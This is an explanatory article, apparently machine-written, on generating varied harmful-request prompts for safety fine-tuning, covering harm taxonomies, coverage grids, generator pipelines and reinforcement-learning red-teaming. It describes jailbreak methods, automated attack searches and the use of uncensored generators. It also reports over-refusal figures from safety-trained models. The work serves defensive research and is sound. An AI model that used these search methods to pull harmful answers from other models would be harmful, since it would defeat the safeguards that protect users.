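# Generating diverse harmful-request prompts for safety fine-tuning datasets

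## What a safety fine-tuning set contains and why its requests should vary

A large language model learns to write by predicting the next word across a very large body of text, some of which deals with burglary, fraud and poisons. After this stage, called pretraining, and some further training to follow instructions, the model will often help with a harmful request as readily as with a harmless one. Developers counter this with safety fine-tuning, in which they train this model (the target model) on harmful requests paired with safe replies so that it learns to refuse or redirect. People wrote the requests in the early collections by hand, but another language model, the generator model, now writes most of them.

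Public data reflect the change. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) pools 69,454 harmful requests from the best-known public collections. Of these, 48,429 come from WildJailbreak, a set written by language models, and only 4,202 come from the large hand-written collection of 2022.

### One training example

A training example pairs a request with the reply the developer wants. In one example from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023), the request is "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house." The reply apologises, declines to give information that goes against the law, and offers help with something legal instead.

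To build their set, they drew 2,000 questions at random from the attacks on chatbots released with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). They used GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, to turn each question into an instruction and write a safe reply, then reviewed the replies by hand. They mixed between 100 and 2,000 of these pairs into 20,000 ordinary instructions, so refusals made up a small part of the target model's fine-tuning data.

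Sets vary widely in size. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) uses 80 harmful requests, pairs them in rotation with eight stock refusals, and adds 80 harmless instructions with ordinary answers. WildJailbreak has about 262,000 pairs, according to *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), and includes both plain and disguised versions of harmful and harmless requests. According to *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025), WildJailbreak's developers answered the disguised harmful requests with the refusals they already had for the plain versions.

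The safe reply does not have to be a flat refusal. The OpenAI paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes training used for GPT-5, in which the model chooses among three kinds of response. It answers harmless requests in full. When a policy restricts a topic without forbidding it, the model gives general guidance but leaves out the operational detail. When even partial help would be unsafe, it declines, briefly explains why, and suggests an alternative.

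### What the training changes

Fine-tuning on such pairs adjusts the model's internal weights, written θ, so that the desired reply becomes more probable. If x is the request and y is the reply, made up of tokens (words or pieces of words) y₁, y₂ and so on, the training minimises

$$-\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

averaged over all pairs in the set. Here π_θ is the probability that the model assigns to the next token, given the request and the part of the reply that precedes it.

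This formula has no term for harm. Some requests in the set are followed by refusals and others by answers, and any feature that separates the two groups helps lower the sum. If every burglary request contains the word "burgle", the model can lower the sum about as well by detecting that word as by detecting the intention behind it. A developer who wants the model to respond to the harm therefore has to make such accidental features unreliable, which is much of the reason to vary the requests.

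Safety training may change a model's output only slightly. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained models with their pretrained versions on 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when the researchers forced its replies to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". They also measured how far the safety-trained and pretrained models' predictions diverged at each token of harmful answers, and found most of the divergence in the first few tokens.

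On this account, safety fine-tuning mostly affects how a reply opens, and the rest follows from habits formed in pretraining. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) accepts the finding for the models that Qi and colleagues studied, but warns that it does not establish one shallow structure common to all safety-trained models. If the finding holds even roughly, the model hardly needs thousands of examples to learn how to phrase a refusal. It does have to learn when to begin one, and it learns that from the requests in the set.

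### How to tell whether it worked

The aim is refusal generalization, which is how well the model refuses harmful requests that differ in topic, wording or form from those in its training set. Researchers estimate it with the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that draw a harmful answer, so a lower ASR is safer. ASR measures generalization only when the test requests are new to the model. Qi and colleagues use the term only for tests that involve an attack and otherwise use "harmfulness rate", while other papers use ASR for both.

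A person or a model has to decide which answers count as harmful. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers judge again whether an attack had succeeded. Even with the verdict reduced to yes or no, agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was only 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement. Current work mostly uses safety classifiers, which are models that label text as safe or unsafe. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) takes the majority vote of three classifiers.

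A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero, so over-refusal has to be measured too. Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones, as "How can I kill weeds?" does. Bianchi and colleagues found that 500 to 1,000 safety examples were enough to substantially reduce harmful replies from LLaMA 7B, a small model from 2023. With 2,000 examples, the model responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless test questions. They suspected that the training set had too few harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

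Newer models show the same tension. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) fine-tuned three pretrained models on 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a public safety set. They ran three tests before and after fine-tuning. Two measure ASR, one on 2,000 disguised requests from WildJailbreak and the other on 420 prompts from the StrongREJECT benchmark, most of them disguised. The third counts how many of 250 XSTest prompts that look harmful but are harmless the model refuses.

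| Model | ASR, WildJailbreak | ASR, StrongREJECT | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.5% → 47.8% | 65.5% → 34.3% | 6.0% → 59.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 59.1% → 44.2% | 72.1% → 31.0% | 0.4% → 36.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.2% → 35.3% | 33.3% → 7.4% | 17.2% → 62.4% |

The same training greatly reduced ASR on StrongREJECT but had a much smaller effect on the other collection of unfamiliar requests, so testing on StrongREJECT alone would have overstated how well the training worked. The training method also matters. When Nguyen and colleagues used a method that learns from pairs of better and worse replies, with requests from the same source, Gemma's ASR on WildJailbreak dropped to 3.4%. An experiment on the variety of requests therefore has to keep the training method fixed.

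### Wording, intent and framing

Harmful requests can vary in their wording, in the harm the user intends, or in the jailbreak tactics used to frame or disguise them. These three categories come from *TRIDENT* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2025), which measures each one separately.

"How do I break into a house?" and "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house" differ only in wording. "Write a step-by-step guide to spreading a false rumour about a colleague" shares much of its wording with the second request but involves a different harm and a different victim. A count of shared words would place the second and third requests closest together, while a list of harms would group the first two. A set can therefore vary widely in wording but cover few harms, or the reverse. Rewording burglary requests, however many times, doesn't add other harms to the set.

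Variation in wording matters because a change of grammatical form alone can weaken a refusal. Bianchi and colleagues trained three versions of the same model, one on safety questions, one on the same requests rewritten as instructions, and one on an equal mixture. The version trained on questions complied with harmful instructions more often than the other two did. Their test instructions used a limited range of phrasings, so it is unclear how far the effect extends.

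The wording of a request can also affect how larger models respond. Yuan and colleagues describe a case with OpenAI's o3, which had learned to refuse in the older, all-or-nothing way. It fully answered a neutrally worded technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge, but flatly refused a request for the same information that hinted more plainly at misuse. This single example doesn't show how often this happens.

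Framing is the hardest of the three to cover because it is open-ended. A jailbreak tactic changes how a request is presented but not the harm involved, so the text the model receives may look nothing like the plain request in its training set. People looking for weaknesses keep inventing new tactics, so any list of them soon goes out of date.

### Mismatched generalization

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes that a model may refuse a request in one form but answer it in another because of mismatched generalization. Pretraining uses a far larger and more varied body of text than safety training does, so the model acquires many abilities that no safety example covers, such as working in a particular language or an unusual text format. When a harmful request relies on one of these abilities, the model can understand it and carry it out but has not learned to refuse it.

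They used this idea, and a second one, to design attacks on GPT-4 and on Claude v1.3, Anthropic's model at the time. The attacks succeeded on over 96% of the harmful prompts tested, including all 32 in a group drawn from the developers' safety testing. These success rates apply only to those models, which are now three years old. The reasoning still applies, since every later model also has wide abilities and a comparatively narrow set of safety examples.

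This explanation gives a direct reason to vary the requests, because each new region the set covers is one fewer where the model is capable but unrestrained. But variety may be only a partial fix. The second idea in *Jailbroken* is that a model's training to be helpful and to continue text fluently can conflict with its training to be safe. Wei and colleagues attribute this conflict to the objectives themselves, and wider coverage would not obviously resolve it.

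A set also doesn't have to contain every request that the model should refuse. Training on a few hundred examples made LLaMA 7B safer on test requests from several other sources, so some generalization is possible with a small set. A developer needs to know how far that generalization reaches and which additions to the set extend it.

### From hand-written attacks to generated ones

Much of this work grew out of red-teaming, the practice of probing a model for harmful output to correct it. In the largest early manual effort, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers to talk to chatbots and get them to misbehave. The workers produced 38,961 attacks, about 80% of which came from about 15% of the workers. Some workers, who earned more by working faster, used templates, asking for an insulting term for one group after another.

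The dataset also had gaps. The models had been trained on Python code, among other things, yet the researchers saw no attack that asked for harmful code, which is the kind of gap that mismatched generalization predicts. In informal testing, they also found a class of successful jailbreak tactics that the released set lacked. When reviewers sorted a sample of the attacks under 20 topic labels, "Other" was among the common ones, which suggests that the list of harms was incomplete too.

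By then, a team at DeepMind and New York University had tried having a model write the test cases. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues argue that writing them by hand is expensive, which limits their number and diversity. In their procedure, a generator model writes a question, the target model replies, and a classifier marks offensive replies. They sampled half a million questions this way for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew an offensive reply.

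They then tried to raise that yield with reinforcement learning, rewarding the generator whenever its question led to an offensive reply. In the most aggressive version, the success rate rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", as in asking what someone would do if they were invisible. This is mode collapse, where a generator produces a few kinds of output again and again. Automation can therefore reproduce the crowdworkers' template habit at a much larger scale.

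Diversity therefore became a goal in itself. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) report in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* that earlier reward-based methods, even with an explicit bonus for novelty, either collapsed into similar prompts or failed to find effective attacks. They designed a search that keeps many different successful prompts, then used those prompts for safety fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model resisted attacks from other reward-based methods better than models trained on those methods' own prompts. But the new prompts were more effective as well as more varied, so the improvement can't be attributed to variety alone. It is still an open question whether a set that scores as more diverse produces better refusals on new requests.

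## Planning coverage and writing requests from a harm taxonomy

The crowdworkers in Anthropic's early red-teaming project chose their own topics, and the researchers saw no attacks asking for harmful code. A developer using a model to generate requests can guard against such gaps by deciding beforehand what the set should cover. Most plans start from a harm taxonomy (a list of harm categories, often with subcategories) and set a number of requests for each entry.

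Datasets made without such a plan tend to cluster around a few familiar harms. Wu and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, to sort the requests in six earlier datasets into 14 categories. Most of the requests fell under violent crimes, non-violent crimes or sexual content. Part of this skew may come from the categories, since "non-violent crimes" covers many offences and would be large in almost any dataset.

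### Choosing a taxonomy

Wu and colleagues built their own set, TRIDENT-Core, around the same 14 categories, which they credit to Llama Guard 3 and the industry consortium MLCommons. The categories range from broad ones, such as violent crimes, to narrow ones, such as code interpreter abuse, the misuse of a tool that lets a model run programs. Borrowing such a list makes it practical to count the set's requests in each category, using a classifier trained on the list.

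Other schemes have more levels. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy et al., 2024) describes a three-level taxonomy that IBM used to train a family of safety classifiers. It has four broad categories (privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses) and 13 subcategories, each divided into leaf topics, the finest entries. *SAGE-RT* (Kumar, Kumar et al., 2024) goes into more detail, taking 6 broad categories and 32 subcategories from ALERT, an existing safety benchmark, and using a language model to split these into leaf topics. The paper gives the number of leaves as 279 in one place and 320 in another, and puts the total number of topics at about 1,500.

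A coarse taxonomy can hide gaps within its categories. Fifty requests under "non-violent crimes" could all concern shoplifting, and the category would still look well covered. Kumar and colleagues criticize ALERT for this problem because its catch-all subcategory for sexual content groups very different harms together. A generator given only that label can miss some of them.

A fine scheme exposes those gaps but is harder to use. Neighbouring leaves overlap, so two of them can yield the same request, and few people could check hundreds of definitions against one another. Each leaf also gets less data. SAGE-RT has 51,000 prompts for 1,500 topics, or about 34 per topic, while TRIDENT-Core has 26,311 requests for 14 categories, or nearly 1,900 per category. And when a language model writes the leaves, the list can look complete even if it omits some harms.

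In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) planned a benchmark for safety classifiers and similar filters. They judged existing taxonomies either too granular, with more than 50 categories, or not exhaustive enough. Some also had several entries for cyberattacks but only a single entry covering assault, drug offences and harassment. The researchers chose 11 categories, three of which match systemic risks named in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

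This uneven detail matters because developers usually set a quota for each entry. Suppose a taxonomy has five entries for cyberattacks and the single combined entry for assault, drug offences and harassment. If the developer asks for 50 requests per entry, the set will have 250 requests about cyberattacks and perhaps 17 about assault. A reasonable compromise is to count requests by a dozen or so categories of similar breadth, and to list roughly ten subtopics under each to guide the generator.

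### A worked coverage grid

Take 14 categories with 10 subtopics each, which makes 140 subtopics. The form of the request should vary as well, since the model that Bianchi and colleagues trained only on harmful questions complied more often with harmful instructions. The plan might therefore include five formats: a question, an instruction, an email, a social media post and a short story. It might also include three types of asker, say a novice, a professional and someone with a grievance. Crossing all of these gives a coverage grid of

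$$14 \times 10 \times 5 \times 3 = 2{,}100 \text{ cells.}$$

A generator can fill 2,100 cells cheaply, but a person who checks one request a minute would need 35 hours. The developer can cut the work to a third by rotating the asker instead of crossing it with everything else. Each subtopic then gets five requests, one in each format, and the askers take turns:

| | Question | Instruction | Email | Post | Story |
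|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtopic 1 | novice | professional | grievance | novice | professional |
| Subtopic 2 | professional | grievance | novice | professional | grievance |
| Subtopic 3 | grievance | novice | professional | grievance | novice |

The pattern repeats from subtopic 4 onwards. The total is 140 × 5 = 700 requests, which cover all 700 pairs of subtopic and format and all 420 pairs of subtopic and asker. Fewer requests would not be enough, because each pair of subtopic and format needs its own request.

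The starting asker shifts by one from each subtopic to the next, so any three consecutive subtopics cover every combination of format and asker. Without the shift, every question in the set would come from a novice and every instruction from a professional.

The 1,400 cells left empty are specific three-way combinations, such as a professional's email about one subtopic. If the target model fails only on one of these combinations, the smaller grid can miss the failure. This risk seems acceptable for a first version of the dataset, and the developer can later fill whole rows for the subtopics that matter most.

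Filling every cell of the grid does not guarantee variety or complete coverage, because requests in different cells may be nearly the same and the taxonomy may omit some harms. The harmless requests in the set should use the same formats and askers as the harmful ones. Otherwise the target model may learn to refuse any request for a short story or angry email, because the training formula rewards relying on such accidental features.

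### Equal or risk-weighted shares

The 700-request grid gives each category 50 requests. Equal shares are easy to explain and stop common harms from crowding out rare ones. They also suit a test set, where the developer wants to measure each category about equally well. Waibl and colleagues put 100 requests in each of their 11 harm categories. If a classifier catches about half of the requests in a category, the catch rate estimated from 100 requests has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

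Equal shares make less obvious sense for training. The harms differ in how much damage a single answer can do, how often users ask, and how often the target model already refuses. A developer can take account of this without giving up coverage by treating the grid as a minimum and distributing extra requests by weight. If category c has weight w_c, the minimum per category is m, and E extra requests are available, then the category receives

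$$n_c = m + E \cdot \frac{w_c}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

If each of 14 categories gets a minimum of 50 requests and another 350 are divided in proportion to weight, a category with weight 3 gets about 116 requests when the other 13 have weight 1. Each of the others gets about 72, which is still enough for every subtopic to appear in every format.

Choosing the weights is harder than applying them. Weighting by how often users ask would leave too few examples of rare but catastrophic harms. Weighting by severity could add many refusals in fields such as chemistry, where most questions are harmless, and so increase over-refusal there. The most defensible weight is probably the target model's failure rate in each category on a pilot run of the grid, adjusted upwards for the gravest harms. Neither Wu and colleagues, who aimed for an even spread, nor Waibl and colleagues tested equal shares against weighted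 ones. A model that Wu and colleagues trained on only two of the 14 categories did worse on the rest, which gives some support for setting a minimum in every category.

### From a cell to a request

A cell specifies a request's subject, form and asker, but the generator still has to supply the asker's goal. The simplest method is to describe the cell and ask for a few requests at once. Padhi and colleagues prompted two versions of Mistral's open model Mixtral with a subcategory, a leaf topic and its description. They asked for five varied requests each time, as specific and realistic as possible.

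AART (AI-Assisted Red Teaming), a method from 2023, builds requests from a grid. A language model first lists topics, task formats such as emails or memos, and demographic features, and a person picks which to keep. A template then combines one topic, one format and one demographic feature, and the model writes a request to match.

Requests written from a varied grid can still sound alike. Kumar and colleagues say AART's requests are repetitive because the template gave the model too little direction, so it kept choosing the same formats or began many requests with the same phrase. Wu and colleagues measured how much the requests within each of seven sets shared the same word sequences. Their results support the criticism, though both groups were promoting rival methods. AART's set had the most overlap, with a score of 0.13 against 0.04 to 0.08 for the others.

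SAGE-RT tries to give the generator more to work with by having it write a longer text before any request. The process has five steps:

1. Mixtral splits each subcategory into leaf topics.
2. For each leaf and each of several text types (blogs, articles, book summaries and social media posts), Mixtral writes five writing assignments.
3. A model without safety training carries out the assignments.
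4. Mixtral extracts requests from each finished text in nine forms, among them a direct question, a coding task, a question about one step of a larger task, and a question with constraints such as the asker's age or budget.
5. In later rounds, Mixtral rewrites the requests so that they differ from the earlier ones, for instance by changing the character in a role-play.

The intermediate text supplies details that taxonomies don't list. For example, an article about burglary is likely to mention finding an empty house and selling stolen goods, and each of these can become a separate request. A generator given only the word "burglary" is more likely to keep writing requests about breaking in.

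One pass through every combination of 279 leaves, four text types, five assignments and nine forms would give 50,220 requests, close to the 51,000 that Kumar and colleagues report. Most of these requests put the same material into different forms, so the total is a poor measure of how many distinct harms the set covers.

Kumar and colleagues' main result is an attack success rate of 100% for GPT-4o across the 32 subcategories. They count a subcategory as a success if even one request in it draws a harmful answer, so the figure doesn't measure what share of the requests succeeded.

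### Requests written in character

Having the generator write as a particular person also gives it more direction. Wu and colleagues did this for TRIDENT-Core, using a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its safety training removed. For each of the 14 categories, the model generates specific scenarios. From a scenario it derives a persona with an occupation, a personality and a life history. It then generates further personas connected to the first and writes a request in the role of each.

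For defamation, the path might go from a scenario about a workplace feud to an employee who lost a promotion, then to the employee's friend, who runs a gossip page. The friend would write differently from the employee and might want something different. Wu and colleagues argue that enough such steps lead to harms outside the original 14 categories.

The next stage of their pipeline may undo some of that, because it keeps only the requests that Llama Guard 3 labels unsafe. The 14 categories come from the same classifier, so it may miss a harm that fits none of them, and the request would be dropped. A second check removes requests worded too much like others in the set. However, Wu and colleagues report that TRIDENT-Core was more evenly spread than six earlier sets, even when they sorted the requests by two other taxonomies. They also acknowledge that relying on an 8-billion-parameter generator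 limited the diversity and quality of the data.

*AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) starts from personas rather than a taxonomy or seed requests. The personas come from a public collection that a language model derived from web text, and the generator, Mistral Large 2, writes a harmful request from the point of view of each one. Many other automated methods start with a small collection of existing harmful requests, the seeds, and have a model rewrite them. The results tend to stay close to the seeds in meaning.

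AutoRed selects requests without a taxonomy, keeping those most likely to draw harmful answers. Diao and colleagues sent a small batch of requests to six target models and scored each request by the number of models that answered harmfully. They then trained another model to predict this score so that they no longer had to query all six. The generator revised requests with low predicted scores. The final sets have 820 requests with a score of 6 and 6,342 with a score of 5.

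These two sets scored 0.83 and 0.80 on an embedding-based measure of the average difference in meaning between pairs of requests. The best of five seed-based methods scored 0.67, but this was an easy comparison because those methods mostly disguise existing requests and don't look for new harms.

Generating requests without seeds also did not produce balanced coverage. Diao and colleagues found that healthcare, construction and manufacturing accounted for about 55% of the personas behind the most successful requests. Half of these personas were advanced practitioners in their field, and only about 2% had a negative attitude. Selecting only the most successful requests may have caused part of this imbalance, because technical requests from calm professionals are harder to recognise as harmful. A developer who uses AutoRed would need to sort its output by a taxonomy to find the gaps.

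The requests seem useful for training. Diao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, a 2024 model, on 2,000 of them paired with refusals, mixed with 7,000 general instructions. The attack success rate fell from 44.6% to 19.4% on disguised requests made by a different method, ReNeLLM, but rose from 2.6% to 3.7% on those made by another, CodeChameleon. They compared the fine-tuned model with the original, not with one trained on seed-based requests, so the improvement can't be attributed to generating requests without seeds.

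### How repeated prompting goes wrong

All these pipelines call the generator thousands of times. In the simplest arrangement, each call omits the earlier outputs, so the model keeps repeating its most probable ideas. Changing the prompt for every cell delays this repetition, but it returns as soon as a cell needs more than a handful of requests.

A small calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a generator has k stock ideas for a subtopic, all equally likely, which together make up a share q of its output, and the rest of its output is new each time. After n independent requests, the expected number of distinct ideas is

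$$k\left[1-\left(1-\frac{q}{k}\right)^{n}\right] + (1-q)\,n.$$

If a generator draws 80% of its requests from 20 stock ideas and the rest are all new, the first 100 requests contain about 40 distinct ideas. The next 900 add only about 180 more, and the other 720 are repeats. Real generators don't divide their output so neatly, but their datasets can grow much faster than the number of distinct ideas for the same reason.

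Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, measured the effect with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from August 2025. They asked it for five exam questions in introductory biology and computer science, cleared the conversation, and repeated this for 200 batches. They then compared the 250 questions in the last 50 batches with those in the first 50. They found that 34% of the late questions nearly duplicated an early one, meaning that the two questions' embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.85, where 1 means that they point in the same direction.

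The 34% figure comes from a single run and is the highest of three results. The same test gave 8.4% for creative writing prompts and 4% for ideas about sustainable packaging. The rate also depends on the embedding model. When Lingo and Chhajer measured the packaging ideas again with another embedding model, the rate fell from 4% to 0.8%. None of the tests used harmful requests. A subtopic such as burglary is narrower than introductory biology, so repetition would probably set in sooner, but a developer should measure the rate on a pilot batch before relying on any of these numbers.

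Making sampling more random helps only to a limited extent, because it changes a model's wording but often leaves the underlying idea the same. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this with 100 harmless open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time. They collected 50 responses to each request from every model, with fairly random sampling settings. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to the same request was above 0.8, on a scale where randomly paired responses scored between 0.1 and 0.2. With a sampling method designed for more variety, 61% of response pairs still scored above 0.8.

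### Giving the generator a memory

Lingo and Chhajer propose a remedy, Dynamic Context Evolution, that combines three mechanisms. The model estimates the probability that another model would produce each idea, and the system discards ideas rated at 10% or more. A memory stores the embedding of every accepted idea and rejects new ones that are too similar. The prompt also changes with each batch. It lists recent ideas to avoid, points out crowded areas, shows how many ideas each category has, and rotates among four strategies, such as directing the model to the emptiest categories or imposing an unusual constraint.

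With this system, the rate of near-duplicates fell to 0% in all three domains, but this largely follows from the setup, because the memory rejects anything with a similarity above 0.85, the same threshold the test uses to count duplicates. Every version that included the memory scored 0%.

The rejection rate is better evidence, because it reflects what the model proposes before the memory removes anything. With Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and packaging ideas, the memory rejected 30.1% of candidates when the prompt stayed the same and 11.0% when it changed with each batch. For exam questions from GPT-5-mini, the rate fell from 15.5% to 8.1%. The changing prompt seems to lead the model to new ideas, though these are again single runs. The evidence on breadth is weaker. A clustering program found 17 or 18 groups of packaging ideas in each of three runs, compared with 2, 14 and 17 for plain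 repeated prompting. The ranking reversed when Lingo and Chhajer allowed smaller groups.

The system's model made up its own category labels, and in the packaging experiment it used 707 different labels for 950 ideas. Almost every category then looked empty, so the instruction to fill the emptiest ones gave little guidance. With a fixed harm taxonomy, each request takes its label from the cell the model is writing for, so the counts still show which cells need more requests.

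Wang, Mehrabi and colleagues (2024), in *DATA ADVISOR*, apply a similar idea to harmful requests. Their method starts from a few seed examples and runs in a loop:

1. A language model in the role of advisor summarises which safety issues the set contains. To keep the input short, it sees only its previous summary and the newest additions, and never the whole set.
2. The advisor reads the summary and names one issue that is missing or underrepresented.
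3. The generator writes new requests on that issue, using a few existing requests as examples.
4. The new requests join the set, and the loop starts again.

In their illustration, the seeds cover self-harm, violence and illegal activities, and a new request adds privacy violations to the summary. The advisor flags cyberbullying as missing, and the generator writes a request about spreading rumours online.

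Wang and colleagues compared this with Self-Instruct, an older method that shows the generator a sample of existing requests and asks for more. Each method used Mistral 7B Instruct to generate 10,000 requests, and the same model wrote the safe replies. They then fine-tuned three 7-billion-parameter models from 2023 (Mistral, Llama 2 and Falcon) on each set plus 9,000 ordinary instructions. They tested the fine-tuned models on two collections of harmful questions, CatQA and BeaverTails, and measured the share of responses that a classifier labelled safe.

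| Average over three models | Self-Instruct | Data Advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in safe responses, CatQA | 41.5 points | 51.6 points |
| Gain in safe responses, BeaverTails | 26.7 points | 31.3 points |

The models trained on Data Advisor's requests also scored 1.6 points higher on average on a test of general knowledge. Data Advisor's requests repeated wording much less than Self-Instruct's. In Data Advisor's set, 91.8% of eight-word sequences were distinct, while the share in Self-Instruct's set never exceeded 42% at any sequence length tested.

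This comparison of two ways to generate data is fairly clean, since the models and the dataset size stayed the same. The advisor pointed the generator to new harms, but the wording also became more varied, so the comparison doesn't show which kind of variety helped. The largest gains on CatQA were in economic harm, where the share of harmful responses was 24 points lower. This would fit with better coverage of harms that Self-Instruct had neglected.

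A developer who already has a coverage grid can improve on the advisor's summary by having a program count the requests in each cell and direct the generator to the emptiest ones. A language model's running summary may lose detail as the set grows, and a mention of cyberbullying doesn't show whether the set has one such request or 500. The advisor is more useful for suggesting harms that no one has listed, which a fixed grid can't do.

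### Mixing several generators

Using several generators may not add much variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues found that different models gave very similar responses to the same request, with average similarities between pairs of models of 71% to 82%. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the responses formed two main groups, one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver.

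Jiang and colleagues also picked out the 50 most similar responses to each request. On average, these came from about eight models, whereas all 50 might have come from a single model if each model's responses were distinctive. The researchers suggest that shared training data or training on other models' output may be the cause, but they did not test either.

The study used harmless requests, so its exact figures may not carry over to harmful ones. It also gave every model identical prompts. A grid with specific subtopics, formats and askers already makes the generated requests more varied, and probably adds more variety than running a second model on the same prompt. A developer can quickly test what a second model adds by having both models fill the same 50 cells and counting the second model's requests that have no close match among the first's.

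There are still good reasons to use more than one generator. Each model has its own style, and a target model trained on the output of a single generator might learn to recognise that style instead of the harm. Waibl and colleagues worried that a classifier might similarly pick up traces of the generator during testing, so they had another model paraphrase all 380 of their generated requests. Generators from different developers may also refuse different things, so one can sometimes write prompts that another refuses to write.

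### Harms the generator declines to write about

Most capable models have had safety training, and many will refuse to write certain harmful requests even for a safety dataset. Refusals are likely to be most frequent for the gravest harms in the taxonomy, which are the ones the target model most needs to refuse.

If a pipeline runs until it reaches its target number of requests, the total hides shortfalls in the categories that the generator often refuses. Suppose the plan calls for 700 requests in 14 equal categories, but the generator refuses four out of five attempts in two of them and none in the rest. If the pipeline cycles through the categories until it has 700 requests, those two end up with about 11 each instead of the planned 50, and the other 12 have about 56 each.

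Removing the generator's safety training only partly helps. Kumar and colleagues tried two models that their makers advertise as uncensored, but both still refused many of the writing tasks, so they settled on a third. Wu and colleagues also used an uncensored model, but such models are often small, and theirs had the limits on diversity already described. AutoRed needs a generator that follows instructions well but has weak safety training, and Diao and colleagues expect suitable models to become scarcer as safety training improves.

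Other sources can fill some of the gaps. Waibl and colleagues planned for each category to have 30 handwritten requests, 40 from existing datasets and 30 from a generator, partly to limit the bias of any one source. Existing datasets had too few requests for two categories, harm to minors and "integrity and quality", and the researchers chose on ethical grounds not to write requests about harm to minors by hand. For both categories, they raised the share of generated requests, using an uncensored model and checking every request themselves.

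A developer should record refusals for each cell of the taxonomy and set a target for each category instead of one for the whole set. If a cell stays empty after several attempts with different generators, it is better to list it as a known gap than to reach the total with more requests from another category, such as burglary.

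## Searching for varied requests that the target model still answers

A coverage grid determines what the generator writes about, but the target model may already refuse most of the resulting requests, and those add little to training. If the target already predicts the first word of a refusal with probability 0.99, that word adds about 0.01 to the fine-tuning loss. At a probability of 0.05, it adds about 3.0, some 300 times as much. A developer who can check only a few thousand requests therefore has good reason to focus on those the target still answers.

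Generating requests without feedback from the target model can yield very few that it still answers. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) used a small generator, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to imitate requests from two existing safety datasets, then sent the results to four small models from 2024 and 2025. A safety classifier judged about 98% of the replies safe, so a thousand requests exposed fewer than 20 failures. A stronger generator working from a detailed plan would probably find more, but it would still have no feedback from the target.

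The alternative is to search with reinforcement learning, rewarding the generator when a classifier scores the target's reply as harmful. Perez and colleagues tried this in 2022, and their generator put the word "invisible" in most of its questions. Much of the later work changes the objective to prevent this kind of repetition.

### The basic objective and why it collapses

Let π(x) be the probability that the generator writes request x, and R(y) the classifier's harm score, from 0 to 1, for the target's reply y. The basic objective is

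$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\big] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first term is the average harmfulness of the replies. The second penalizes unnatural text. It is the average of log(π(x)/π_ref(x)) over the generator's requests, where π_ref is the language model before this training began, so it grows when the generator often produces requests to which π_ref assigns low probability. The weight of the penalty is λ.

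Suppose a target has three weaknesses, and the three corresponding kinds of request earn rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. Without the penalty, moving any probability from the second or third kind to the first raises the average reward. The generator with the highest average reward therefore writes only the first kind, even though the other two are nearly as good. Sampling in proportion to reward would spread the output almost evenly across all three, and raising the rewards to the tenth power first would give a distribution between these two.

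| Rule | First kind (1.0) | Second kind (0.9) | Third kind (0.8) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise reward | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| In proportion to reward | 37% | 33% | 30% | 0.91 |
| In proportion to reward to the tenth power | 69% | 24% | 7% | 0.96 |

For a training set, giving up 9% of the average reward to get two more kinds of request is a good bargain.

Raising the reward to a power matters because most real requests fail. If we add 1,000 kinds of request with a reward of 0.01 each, sampling in proportion to reward draws 79% of the output from them. Raising the rewards to the tenth power reduces that share to practically zero. A higher power wastes fewer requests but brings the generator closer to maximising reward.

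In theory, the penalty also prevents total collapse. At the exact optimum of the full objective, each request has a probability proportional to π_ref(x)·exp(R/λ). If the three kinds are equally likely under the original model, their shares are 67%, 24% and 9% when λ is 0.1. When λ is 0.01, the first kind's share is more than 99.99%.

Training rarely benefits from this. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, found that a heavier penalty restores variety but makes the generator much less effective, because it keeps the generator close to a model that is bad at finding failures. The generator also learns mainly from its own recent output. Once most of that output is one kind of request, it rarely writes other kinds and so is rarely rewarded for them.

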